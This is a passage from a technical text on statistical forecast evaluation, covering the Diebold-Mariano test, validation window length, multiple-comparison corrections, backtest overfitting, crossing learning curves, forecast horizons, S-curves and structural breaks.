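Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for a difference between two sets of forecasts in 1995. It divides the average loss differential, $\bar d$, by an estimate of its standard error:

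$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega/n}}, \qquad \hat\omega = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{q}w_k\hat\gamma_k.$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differential, $\hat\gamma_k$ is the differential's covariance with its value $k$ periods earlier, and the weights $w_k$ usually shrink as $k$ grows. The sum allows for the autocorrelation discussed above. If the two sets of forecasts are equally accurate, $DM$ is approximately standard normal in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) call the calculation essentially a robust $t$-statistic, and credit the test's instant success to this simplicity and to the wide choice of loss functions.

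Showing that one model is significantly better takes much more evidence than picking the model that is probably better. With $\delta = 0.1s$ and 100 independent errors, the better model ranks first 84% of the time but has a significant lead only 17% of the time. An 80% chance of a significant lead would require about 785 independent errors. An insignificant result is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

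The test can also be impossible to compute in short samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that the variance estimate $\hat\omega$ is often negative for forecasts several periods ahead. A negative estimate has no real square root, so the forecaster has to estimate the variance another way.

Another problem arises when one model contains the other, as when a regression adds a variable to a simpler one. If the added variable is useless, the two models' forecasts become identical as the training window grows. The differential and its standard error then both shrink towards zero, and their ratio no longer follows a normal distribution. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) avoids this by adding a small random disturbance to the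 numerator and denominator.

In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), Diebold objects to using the Diebold-Mariano test to compare models. He explains that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, whatever their origin, and that simpler and more convincing full-sample methods exist for comparing models. This fits Inoue and Kilian's finding that in-sample tests usually have more power than out-of-sample tests, though full-sample methods can't compare every kind of candidate.

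### How long a validation window has to be

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, calculated how much validation data it takes to show that one model is better than another. Ashley simulated a million pairs of error series with equal variances and recorded the ratios of their mean squared errors that chance exceeded only 5% of the time. The table converts those ratios into the smallest reductions in mean squared error that would be significant in a one-sided test, assuming normal errors.

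| Correlation between the models' errors | Autocorrelation of each model's errors | 20 errors | 40 errors | 80 errors | 160 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 54% | 41% | 31% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 49% | 37% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 56% | 44% | 34% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 29% | 21% | 15% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 34% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 45% | 37% | 29% |

Ashley concludes that establishing a 20% reduction in error typically requires more than 100 validation errors, and that windows much shorter than 40 errors are unlikely to be adequate. This requirement is slightly strict, because Ashley counts an error ratio of 1.2 as a 20% reduction, although it is a 17% reduction from the larger error. The number required also depends heavily on how similar the models are. When their errors have a correlation of 0.9 and little autocorrelation, about 40 errors are nearly enough. Few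 businesses can set aside even 40 months of data.

One of Ashley's examples compares forecasts of quarterly growth in US share prices from 1975 to 1998. An ARMA model, which is an ARIMA model without differencing, had a mean squared error 8% lower than that of a forecast of constant growth. The difference was not significant even at the 10% level, although the comparison used 96 forecast errors from the validation period. The model's 16% advantage over a forecast of no change was significant at the 6% level.

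A second example shows why an impressive result from a short window deserves suspicion. Two models of US wheat consumption differed only in whether they used prices from Kansas City or Chicago. Over 16 quarters, the Kansas City model's mean squared error was 19% lower, and a bootstrap test gave a significance level between 0.3% and 3%. A plot of the errors revealed one extreme quarter in 1996. Without that quarter, the advantage fell to 15% and the typical significance level rose to 8%.

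### Should a model have to win significantly?

Many forecasters keep a simple benchmark unless a more complex model beats it by a statistically significant margin. In *On the usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano test* (2011), Costantini and Kunst argue against this practice for two reasons. First, the test gives the benchmark a large advantage by starting from the hypothesis that both models are equally accurate, which is almost never exactly true. Second, ranking models on withheld data already guards against needless complexity, and in large samples it works like an information criterion. If selection by AIC is equivalent to a test at a level of about 14%, adding an independent 5% test means the complex model has to pass at a combined level of about 0.7%. In practice the two decisions are related, so the combined test is less strict than this.

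In a longer study, *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models* (2018), Costantini and Kunst measured how the extra test affects accuracy. They simulated time series, compared two models on one-step forecasts of the second half of each series, and used the selected model to forecast one more value.

In the main experiment, the simple model predicted each value from the previous one, and the complex model also used the previous forecast error. Choosing the model with the lower error was equivalent to a test at a significance level of roughly 20%. With 50 observations, adding a Diebold–Mariano test with correct critical values improved the forecasts when the extra term was useless or nearly useless, but otherwise made them worse. With 100 observations, the test helped in far fewer cases. With the standard normal critical values, which are wrong here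 because one model contains the other, the procedure often selected the simple model even when the extra term mattered a lot. AIC performed about as well as the corrected test and was much faster.

The other experiments were more favourable to testing. In one, the true process was more complex than either candidate. According to the 2011 paper, the extra test improved accuracy in 34 of 48 versions with 100 observations and reduced it in 10. With 200 observations, it improved accuracy in 25 and reduced it in 12. But the benchmark model was the more accurate candidate in most versions, so any rule that favoured it would have done well.

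The test made almost no difference on data from a model of US output growth that switches between recession and expansion. Among 1,000 series of 100 observations, it improved the forecast in 123 and worsened it in 122. Costantini and Kunst conclude that the test reduced accuracy in a final experiment, which imitated British inflation, but their results show the opposite. With 200 observations, the mean squared error was 0.191 without the test and 0.183 with it. Always using the simple model also gave 0.183.

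Across these experiments, the test helped when the benchmark was the better model and did harm otherwise. Requiring significance therefore favours the benchmark, which makes sense if the forecaster has other evidence that the benchmark is better. Without such evidence, if two models cost the same to run, the one with the lower validation error is the better choice, however small the difference.

Switching costs can justify a stricter standard for changing models, but 5% significance is a poor one, because a long window can make a tiny improvement significant and a short window can leave a valuable one insignificant. A shop that has to pay for new software could instead estimate how much of the lead is likely to last and compare the resulting savings with the cost.

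### Testing the best of many candidates

An ordinary significance test of the top-ranked model does not account for how many models were compared. Suppose a forecaster tests 50 models that are no better than the benchmark, each at a one-sided 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one model will appear significantly better is 92%. To keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, the top-ranked model would have to beat the benchmark by 3.08 standard errors instead of the usual 1.64.

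Comparisons with the same benchmark are not independent, so the right threshold depends on how closely the models' results are related. Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, estimates it by resampling:

1. Calculate each candidate's average advantage over the benchmark in the validation window, and record the largest.
2. Create an artificial window by randomly drawing blocks of consecutive periods from the real one. Use the same blocks for every model.
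3. Calculate each candidate's advantage in the artificial window and subtract its advantage in the real one, so that what remains is noise. Record the largest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The $p$-value is the share of repetitions in which the result of step 3 is at least as large as that of step 1.

Using the same blocks for every model preserves the similarities between models, so 50 near-copies raise the threshold much less than 50 unrelated models do. Very poor models can still make the test too cautious, because their noise can produce the largest value in step 3 even though they had no chance of winning. Hansen refined the test in 2005 by dividing each advantage by its standard error and limiting the influence of clearly inferior models.

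The reality check requires a benchmark. Where there isn't one, Corradi and Distaso, in a survey of tests for comparing many models, suggest the model confidence set, which removes poor models and keeps those that are similarly accurate. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, designed it to work like a confidence interval, so that the set contains the best model with a chosen level of confidence, such as 90%. The procedure starts with all the candidates and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the procedure drops the worst model and tests the rest, repeating this until the test no longer rejects. Bernardi and Catania, in *The Model Confidence Set package for R*, turned the procedure into software.

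A set with many models usually means the data are too noisy to separate them, and doesn't show that they are equally good. With 12 monthly errors, most reasonable candidates will remain in the set. The forecaster can choose among them by cost or ease of use with little risk of ignoring strong evidence. The confidence level applies only to conditions in the validation window, so it doesn't account for later changes in which model is best.

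### Hidden choices of split, window and dataset

A forecaster who compares only two models can still have many chances of a lucky result, by running the comparison in several ways and reporting the most favourable one. This has a similar effect to testing more models, but readers usually can't see how many versions the forecaster tried.

Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, measured how much false positives increase when researchers choose the split between training and validation data after seeing the results. They tested whether adding a useless predictor improves forecasts. With a split fixed in advance, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time. If a researcher tries every split from 10% to 90% of the sample and reports the best result, the rate rises to 15%. With five useless predictors instead of one, it is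 nearly 22%.

The false positives came mostly from late splits, which leave a short validation window. Trying only the splits between 80% and 90% of the sample raised the false positive rate above 10%. Genuine predictors were easiest to detect with an early split, because the test then uses more forecast errors.

Hansen and Timmermann correct for the search by comparing the smallest $p$-value across all splits with a stricter threshold. For one extra predictor, this $p$-value must be below 1.3% to count as significant at the 5% level. They applied this rule to monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. The gap between the yields of riskier and safer corporate bonds appeared to predict returns, with a smallest $p$-value of 3.4%, but after the correction it was not significant even at the 10% level. The dividend yield remained significant, with a smallest $p$-value below 0.1%.

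Researchers can also choose the length of a sliding training window. Studies of exchange rates have used windows ranging from 93 months to 104 quarters (26 years). Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, simulated series of 200 observations and tried every window from 30 to 170 observations. Reporting only the best result raised the false positive rate of three common 5% tests to between 17.5% and 25.3%. Even with only five window lengths, the rate exceeded 13%.

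A test that uses one arbitrary window can also miss a model that works. Rossi and Inoue's test searches over all the windows but uses a higher critical value to allow for the search. On monthly exchange rates from 1973 to 2008, it found much more evidence than a test with a single 120-month window that economic models can beat a random walk. The models did best with short windows, possibly because the economic relationships were changing.

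Researchers who develop new forecasting methods can also choose the datasets for the comparison. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, compared 13 methods on standard datasets, including data from the M3, M4 and M5 competitions. They looked for the small group of datasets that would make each method look best, because published studies typically use three to six.

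With four datasets, 46% of the methods could rank first and 77% could rank in the top three. With three datasets, the figures were more than 54% and 92%. With six, 77% could still reach the top three. Informer and TCN, two neural networks whose ranks on individual datasets ranged from 1 to 13, could come first with five datasets. Roque and colleagues estimate that using six datasets instead of three reduces by about 40% the risk of wrongly naming a method the best.

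These percentages describe the worst case. There are more than 700 ways to choose four datasets from the collection, and a method counts as a possible winner if it ranks first in just one of them. The percentages therefore show what a researcher could achieve by picking datasets to favor a method, but they are not much use for estimating how often an ordinary choice of datasets misleads. Some of the variation in rankings also reflects real differences in performance, since a method can be good for hourly electricity data and poor for yearly economic series. A company with hourly data may be right to care only about the hourly results.

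### Overfitted backtests

Trading strategies are an extreme case because financial returns are very noisy and a computer can try millions or even billions of variations of a strategy. Developers judge a strategy with a backtest, which simulates how it would have performed on past prices. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Bailey, Ger and colleagues warn in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* that the variation with the best backtest score often performs very poorly on new data.

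The formula for the best of many models shows how easily this happens. With $y$ years of data, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{y}$, or 0.45 for five years. The best of 50 worthless strategies would on average have a Sharpe ratio of 1.0, and the best of 1,000 would have one of 1.45. Many investors would find either figure attractive. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that a fairly small number of trials is enough to produce high simulated performance, and notes that analysts rarely report how many they ran. Without that number, an investor can't tell how much of a Sharpe ratio comes from choosing the best of many trials.

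A developer who has kept the results of every trial can estimate the probability of backtest overfitting, which is the probability that the strategy with the best results on one part of the data will rank below the median on the rest. The usual method divides the history into an even number of blocks, selects the best strategy on half of them, and ranks that strategy on the other half. It repeats this for every way of choosing half the blocks, which gives 12,870 splits if there are 16 blocks. The estimate is the share of splits in which the selected strategy ranks below the median.

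If none of the strategies has any skill, the probability is about 50%. In the earlier example of 50 models with real differences in skill and 12 periods of data, it would be about 22%. A low figure shows that the ranking is consistent within the historical data, but the winner may still lose money, since it only has to beat the median of the other candidates. Many of the splits use later data to select a strategy and earlier data to test it, so the method can't show whether an old ranking will hold after the market changes. The estimate can also be misleading if it leaves out failed trials.

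Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that glitters is not gold*, compared backtests of 888 trading strategies with at least six months of later results. Users had developed the strategies on Quantopian, an online platform for writing and testing trading algorithms. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained only about 1% to 2% of the variation in later performance, equivalent to a correlation of 0.10 to 0.14.

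Sampling error alone could produce such a weak link. Over six months, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is 1.41, so the later results were mostly noise. If the strategies' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 and every backtest covered five years, the backtests would explain only about 6% of the variation in six-month results, even with no overfitting and no change in the market. If the true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3, the backtests would explain 1.3%, in line with what Wiecki and colleagues found.

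The study's better evidence of overfitting is that the more often a developer had backtested a strategy, the further its later performance tended to fall short of the backtest. Noise in the later results can't easily explain that pattern, because it would affect heavily tested and lightly tested strategies alike.

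## Rankings that change with training length and forecast horizon

A ranking can reverse even when there is plenty of validation data and the process behind the series never changes. Some models need much more training data than others to reach their best accuracy, and some forecast well only a few periods ahead. A ranking that is correct for a short training window or a short horizon may therefore be wrong for the conditions in which the forecaster will use the model.

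### Learning curves that cross

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as its training window grows. In the regression formulas for new outcomes, models differ only in their excess error, the part above the unpredictable noise:

$$\text{excess error} = b + \frac{c}{n}.$$

Here $b$ is the error from leaving out real effects, which more data can't reduce, and $c/n$ is the error from estimating the model with $n$ observations. In a linear regression with a noise variance of 1, $c$ is the number of coefficients.

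Suppose a simple model has $b = 0.20$ and $c = 2$, while a flexible one has $b = 0.05$ and $c = 20$. Their curves cross where $0.15 = 18/n$, which gives $n = 120$.

| Training observations | Simple model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.233 | 0.383 |
| 120 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| 240 | 0.208 | 0.133 |
| 480 | 0.204 | 0.092 |

The simple model is better than the flexible model with 60 training observations, so even a million validation errors at that training length would only confirm the choice of the simple model. With 480 training observations, its excess error is more than double the flexible model's.

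Testing at two training lengths can reveal the reversal in advance. With 40 observations, the flexible model's error is 0.30 higher than the simple model's, and with 80 it is 0.075 higher. The curve of the form $b + c/n$ through both differences reaches zero at 120 observations. Sampling error makes such an extrapolation rough, but a gap that shrinks quickly as the training window grows is a good reason to test again later.

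### Learning curves in real data

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares measured learning curves on 90 series in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (2019), with training sets of 18 to 1,000 observations. For forecasts one step ahead, statistical methods were more accurate on short training sets, and machine-learning methods overtook them on longer ones. The researchers concluded that earlier evidence against machine learning held only for extremely small samples. The experiment is seven years old, so the lead may change at a different training length for current models.

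*Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities* (Moosbrugger, Seiler and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts of the next day's hourly electricity use for 20 simulated communities of 50 London households. The test period was October to December 2013, and the training data came from the months immediately before it. The persistence forecast repeats the load from a week earlier, the nearest-neighbour method averages the 40 most similar past hours, and the Transformer is a neural network. Errors are mean absolute errors as a percentage of the average load.

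| Months of training | Persistence | Nearest neighbours | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.8% | 15.8% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 12.8% | 15.8% | 16.4% |
| 6 | 12.8% | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| 9 | 12.8% | 12.6% | 11.4% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| 15 | 12.8% | 11.2% | 10.9% |

A community that ranked the methods after six months would choose persistence, but after nine months it would choose the Transformer. Moosbrugger and colleagues recommend this switch for new communities.

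The number of observations doesn't fully explain the crossing, however. A curve of the form $b + c/n$ through the Transformer's errors at two and 12 months predicts an error of 12.2% with six months of data, which is below that of persistence, but the actual error was 14.4%. The six-month window ran from April to September and contained no winter, while the nine-month window included winter months. The nearest-neighbour method's error fell by almost four percentage points between the two. Nine months of data without the cold season might not have been enough. The better forecasts also saved little extra money. When the communities used the forecasts to run a shared battery, the best neural network cut energy costs by 8.06% and the nearest-neighbour method by 8.01%.

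Early rankings can't include some models because there isn't yet enough data to train them. In *A comparative study of deep learning and ensemble learning* (2025), the neural networks that forecast traffic 30 days ahead also needed 30 days of input, so two months of data was too little to train them. Their accuracy declined when the training window shrank from 20 months to 12, and more sharply at six. XGBoost did well with a single month of training data.

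More training data doesn't guarantee that a neural network will overtake a simpler model. In *Rethinking deep learning* (2025), two neural networks predicted the amount of water stored on and under land less accurately than a linear regression did. Switching from monthly to daily data increased their training set from 55,620 to 375,435 points, but they were still less accurate. This is weaker evidence than such a large increase would normally provide, because the daily targets were 30-day averages. Two neighbouring targets share 29 of their 30 days, so the extra points added much less than a sevenfold increase in information.

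### What to do with early folds

A rolling-origin test with an expanding window averages errors from many training lengths. The forecasts from the first few origins come from models trained on little data. If the models' learning curves cross, these early forecasts can cause the test to rank one model first even though another is more accurate with more training data.

Suppose the forecaster has 240 observations and tests the two models above on one-step-ahead forecasts, starting with a training window of 24 observations. The next table gives the models' expected excess errors under several ways of treating the early folds. The last row is the one that matters for the next forecast.

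| Folds and weights | Simple model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| All folds, equal weights | 0.221 | 0.265 |
| All folds, weighted by inverse forecast variance | 0.221 | 0.248 |
| All folds, weighted by training length | 0.215 | 0.202 |
| Only folds with at least 120 training observations | 0.212 | 0.166 |
| Model trained on all 240 observations | 0.208 | 0.133 |

With equal weights, the simple model ranks first even though the flexible one is now clearly better. Discarding the folds before the crossing corrects the ranking, but it also discards 96 of the 216 forecast errors, which increases sampling error. The forecaster can discard fewer, because starting at 50 observations is enough to put the flexible model narrowly first on average.

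Weighting keeps every error but gives the early ones less influence. Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2016), in *Finite sample weighting of recursive forecast errors*, proposed replacing the mean squared error with

$$\sum_t w_t e_{t+1}^2, \qquad w_t \propto \frac{1}{f_{t+1}}, \qquad f_{t+1} = 1 + x_{t+1}^\top (X_t^\top X_t)^{-1} x_{t+1},$$

where the weights add up to 1 for each model. The matrix $X_t$ holds the inputs up to the origin $t$, and $x_{t+1}$ holds the inputs for the forecast. $f$ is the variance of the forecast error relative to the noise. The 1 stands for the new noise and the rest for estimation error, which averages roughly $k/t$ for $k$ coefficients.

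These weights don't reduce the influence of early folds enough to correct the ranking in the example. The flexible model's $f$ is 1.83 at the first origin, so its error there still gets 59% as much weight as its error at the last origin. Weights proportional to the training length are cruder but work better here because they reduce the influence of early folds much more.

Brooks and colleagues tested their idea in a simulation with six models. These were a random walk with drift, an autoregression on four past values, three regressions on outside variables and a model whose mean shifts halfway through. Each model in turn generated 10,000 series, and the researchers counted how often the true model had the lowest one-step error. They repeated this for series of 15 to 250 observations. The table shows the results for 25 observations. Using all folds meant forecasting from the sixth observation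 onwards, which gave 20 errors, while using only the last third gave eight. The logarithmic weights grow with the logarithm of the training length.

| True model | All folds, equal weights | All folds, logarithmic weights | Last third only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | 99.0% | 98.9% | 70.1% |
| Autoregression on four values | 81.4% | 87.5% | 95.9% |
| Linear regression | 88.2% | 89.2% | 63.8% |
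| Quadratic regression | 86.4% | 88.5% | 67.7% |
| Regression on a product of two variables | 79.8% | 82.1% | 58.1% |
| Shifting mean | 66.6% | 63.3% | 37.6% |

Keeping the early folds made a big difference for five of the six models, and weighting them added little. The exception was the autoregression, which has five coefficients and made its first forecast from just five observations. The random walk beat it in 18.4% of series when all folds were weighted equally, compared with 2.5% when only the last third of folds counted. The two models' learning curves cross, and the early folds favour the one with fewer coefficients to estimate.

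The opposite mistake was just as common with the late split. When the random walk was the true model, the autoregression ranked first in 22.8% of series of 25 observations and 15.5% of series of 250. The autoregression can reproduce the random walk, so the two make nearly the same forecasts once the training window is long. Early folds separate them because estimating the unneeded coefficients from few observations adds error to the autoregression's forecasts. By the end of a long series that error has almost disappeared, so choosing the autoregression by mistake would do little harm.

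That points to a limitation of the simulation, which counts finding the true model as success even though that model may not be the most accurate when there are only 15 or 25 observations to estimate it. The regressions also used the actual future values of their outside variables, which a forecaster rarely has. On monthly exchange rates from 1973 to 1982, the random walk had the lowest error under every choice of weights.

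Early folds are therefore most useful when the candidates need similar amounts of data, or when the series is so short that the comparison needs every available error. They are most misleading when some candidates are much more flexible than others and the final training window will be much longer than the early ones. Plotting each model's error against training length shows which case applies.

Estimation noise also affects significance tests. Brooks and colleagues report that, with 15 observations, a Diebold–Mariano test on the last third gave false positives 25% of the time instead of the intended 10%. *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) proposes a version that controls the false positive rate regardless of estimation noise. This makes comparisons of past forecasts more reliable, but a forecaster still has to work out how more training data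 would change the comparison.

### Expanding, sliding and averaged windows

With a sliding window of 60 observations, the simple model in the example will always rank first. That ranking is correct if the forecaster also plans to use only the latest 60 observations, but wrong if the forecaster then re-estimates the winning model on all 240. The test should therefore train models on the same number of observations as the forecaster will use for the final model. If that number is all 240, the last folds of an expanding window come closest to it.

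The best training length can differ between models, so a fair comparison may test a simple model trained on 60 observations against a flexible one trained on 240. Choosing the length separately for each model raises the risk that one wins by luck.

Window averaging avoids choosing one training length by estimating the same model on several windows, for example the latest 60, 90 and 120 observations, and averaging the forecasts. If two windows give forecast errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the average has an error variance of 0.9, which is lower than either window's. The gain is smaller when the windows overlap almost completely, and averaging can reduce accuracy if one window is much worse than the rest.

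In *Robust model rankings of forecasting performance*, Bhattacharya and Thomakos (2018) studied short-horizon forecasts of exchange rates and inflation. Averaging over sliding windows improved individual models and gave consistent rankings. More than 50% of the time, it also beat the single window that turned out best in hindsight, which is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known that window in advance. But a win rate above 50% doesn't show how large the gains were, and a ranking that is consistent across training windows may still change in a later period. In an earlier working paper, *Improving forecasting performance by window and model averaging* (2011), they also found that averaging smoothed the path of the forecasts and limited the damage from possible structural breaks.

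### Models for short and long horizons

The best model can change with the horizon even if the forecaster knows every parameter exactly. Take a series with a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise. The correlation between values $h$ periods apart is $0.9^h$. The error variance of the naive forecast is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(y_{t+h} - y_t) = 1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.9^h = 2(1 - 0.9^h).$$

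A forecast that always equals the long-run mean has an error variance of 1. The naive forecast is better as long as $0.9^h$ exceeds one half, which is true up to $h = 6$. The best possible forecast is $0.9^h y_t$, which moves from the last value towards the mean as $h$ grows and has an error variance of $1 - 0.81^h$.

| Horizon | Naive forecast | Long-run mean | Best possible forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
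| 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 1.04 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 1.44 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 18 | 1.70 | 1 | 0.98 |

A forecaster who chooses between the naive forecast and the mean by their accuracy one period ahead, and then uses the winner to forecast 12 periods ahead, will have an error variance 44% higher than with the other method. Averaging over horizons hides this reversal. Over horizons 1 to 12, the naive forecast ranks first with an average error variance of 0.92, although it is worse than the mean at half of them. Over horizons 1 to 18, its average is 1.15 and the mean ranks first.

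Selecting a model for each horizon would mean using the naive forecast for the first six periods and the mean after that. Over 12 periods, this lowers the average error variance from 0.92 to 0.80. But if the last value is 2, the forecast stays at 2 for six periods and then drops to 0. This odd jump suggests that the list is missing a better model, in this case one that returns to the mean gradually.

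Matching the horizon is harder in practice because long-horizon errors contain less information. Suppose a forecaster compares the naive forecast and the mean eight periods ahead, from 100 successive origins. The mean's expected error is 0.14 lower, but successive loss differentials are so highly correlated that 100 of them carry only about as much information as 21 independent ones. The comparison would therefore pick the mean only about two-thirds of the time. In the M3 experiment by Fildes and Petropoulos, choosing a model by its error at the matching horizon usually did worse than choosing by its average error over all horizons.

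A compromise is to choose one model for each group of neighbouring horizons, such as one to three months and four to 12. Each group provides more forecast errors for comparing models than a single horizon does, and little accuracy is lost if the group is narrow enough that one model is clearly best across it. Separate choices also need less evidence when there is a theoretical reason to expect the ranking to reverse, such as when a series is known to return to its mean.

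The forecast horizon can also affect a learning curve. In *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, the machine-learning methods overtook the statistical ones when forecasting one step ahead, but only matched them when forecasting 18 steps ahead. A forecaster planning 18 months ahead would have had much less reason to switch to machine learning.

### Growth curves with the same beginning

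Long horizons are especially risky for growth curves, because models with completely different futures can have almost the same past. An exponential curve grows at a constant rate $k$. A logistic curve begins in the same way but levels off at a ceiling $L$:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\,y\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right).$$

While $y$ is small compared with $L$, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the growth is nearly exponential. The table compares an exponential curve with two logistic curves, all starting at 1 with $k = 0.3$.

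| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.48 | 4.48 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 20.1 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| 20 | 403 | 388 | 288 |
| 30 | 8,103 | 4,476 | 890 |
| 40 | 162,755 | 9,421 | 994 |

The curves differ by at most 2% during the first ten years. With 5% measurement error, neither in-sample fit nor a rolling test over those years can reliably distinguish them. By year 30, the exponential forecast is nine times the lower logistic forecast.

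Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the turning point, where growth begins to slow. For some S-shaped curves, early data contain no information about either. If growth is exactly exponential until $y$ reaches half its ceiling, even perfect measurements before that point fit every higher ceiling equally well. Assuming a logistic shape produces an estimate of the ceiling, but that estimate comes mostly from the assumption. In a simulated epidemic, the fitted turning point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real turning point occurred.

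Growth models fitted to early data can be misleading, as solar power shows. Rypdal (2017), in *Can Limits to Growth in the Renewable Energy Sector be Inferred*, responded to published claims that data on installed capacity revealed a limit, arguing that the data could not be used to choose between an exponential and a logistic model. One logistic fit had put the ceiling for wind and solar together at around 1.8 terawatts, reached in 2030, but solar alone had 2.2 terawatts by 2024.

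In the doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) compared the logistic curve with two other growth curves by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened. The test used the histories of 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones. The earliest forecasts were made from the point at which a technology had reached 5% of its final level, and 68 technologies had enough data by then. In the Gompertz curve, the growth rate falls from the beginning. The Bertalanffy–Richards curve replaces $y/L$ in the logistic equation with $(y/L)^{2/3}$, so growth begins almost exponentially but approaches the ceiling more slowly.

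The thesis reports median absolute errors on a logarithmic scale. The table converts them into the factor by which a typical forecast was too high or too low, for targets from 10% to 100% of the final level.

| Level being forecast | Bertalanffy–Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.41 |
| 25% | 2.48 | 2.81 | 2.23 |
| 50% | 2.78 | 3.39 | 2.98 |
| 70% | 2.73 | 3.35 | 3.61 |
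| 100% | 2.38 | 2.58 | 3.23 |

The Gompertz curve was the most accurate for near targets but the least accurate for distant ones, because its forecasts were systematically too low. A forecaster who ranked the curves by how well they predicted growth from 5% to 10% would have chosen the worst one for predicting the final level.

*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), a working paper based on the same research, describes the forecasts as typically accurate to within a factor of two. But in the thesis, even the best curve typically missed by a factor of more than two for targets of 25% and above. The comparison may also favour the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, because the researchers chose its exponent of $2/3$ using the complete histories of the same technologies. The collection includes only technologies that matured, so it can't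 show how the curves perform on ones that failed early.

Still, these errors are modest for forecasts that can reach decades ahead from so little data. The method makes up for the missing data by assuming that a new technology will follow the same general curve as earlier ones, and by starting from a plausible range of growth rates and ceilings. The ceiling remains uncertain. Wagenvoort estimates that solar power has reached between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual level, and gives a 90% prediction interval of 13 to 470 petawatt-hours for its output in 2050. The thesis also shows that standard fitting methods tend to underestimate the ceiling, sometimes even after 30% of the curve is visible.

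Evidence from outside the series can narrow the range. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) found that, in hindcasts for wind and solar, measures of a technology's growth phase outperformed both year-on-year trends and fitted S-curve parameters. It also found that peak growth in the leading countries gave a reliable upper bound for growth worldwide.

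## Rankings that change when conditions change

A ranking can reverse even if the training length and the horizon stay the same, because the series can change. After a structural break (a lasting change in the process that generates the data), a model that relied on the old conditions can fall behind one that adapts quickly.

Suppose a shop's monthly sales vary independently around 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Forecasting with the average of the last 60 months gives a mean squared error of about 102. The naive forecast, which repeats the previous month's sales, gives 200 because its errors contain the noise of two months. A new housing estate then raises the level of sales to 120. The 60-month average is now 20 too low, so its mean squared error rises to about 500, while the naive forecast is affected for only one month before returning to 200. As new months replace old ones, the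 average improves, and after about two and a half years it is again the more accurate forecast. With an expanding training window that began 60 months before the change, this would take about five years.

The ranking of forecasting models can change while their coefficients stay the same, and *Forecasting in the presence of instabilities* (Rossi, 2019) gives examples of this and of the reverse. A simple case is a regression on one input with a variance of 1 and a true coefficient of 0.2. Using the input lowers the expected squared error by 0.04, but estimating its coefficient from 40 observations adds a fortieth of the noise variance, which is 0.025 if the noise variance is 1 and 0.05 if it is 2. The regression therefore beats a forecast that ignores the input in calm times and loses to it in volatile times. Rossi advises forecasters to track accuracy directly instead of testing the coefficients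 for breaks.

In financial markets, a successful forecasting model can also become less accurate because traders use it. If many traders adopt a profitable rule, their trades change the prices that the rule is meant to predict. Rossi cites a 1999 study by Sullivan, Timmermann and White in which some trading rules stopped working soon after publication. The rules' earlier success may also have been luck, since published rules tend to be those with the best past results.

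### How late an average reacts

Suppose model A's error is 2 lower than model B's in a typical month before a break and 3 higher after it. The forecaster has 36 months of errors from before the break and adds each new month to the average. After $k$ months, A's average lead is

$$\frac{36 \times 2 - 3k}{36 + k},$$

which stays positive until $k$ reaches 24. For two years, the forecaster keeps choosing A at a cost of 3 per month, although every month's errors tend to favour B.

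Ranking the models on only their latest errors shortens the delay but makes the ranking less reliable when conditions are stable. The table assumes that the monthly loss differentials are independent and have a standard deviation of 6.

| Errors used for the ranking | First month after the break in which B leads on average | Chance of wrongly ranking B first just before the break |
|---|---|---|
| All, from 36 months before the break | 25 | 2% |
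| Latest 36 months | 15 | 2% |
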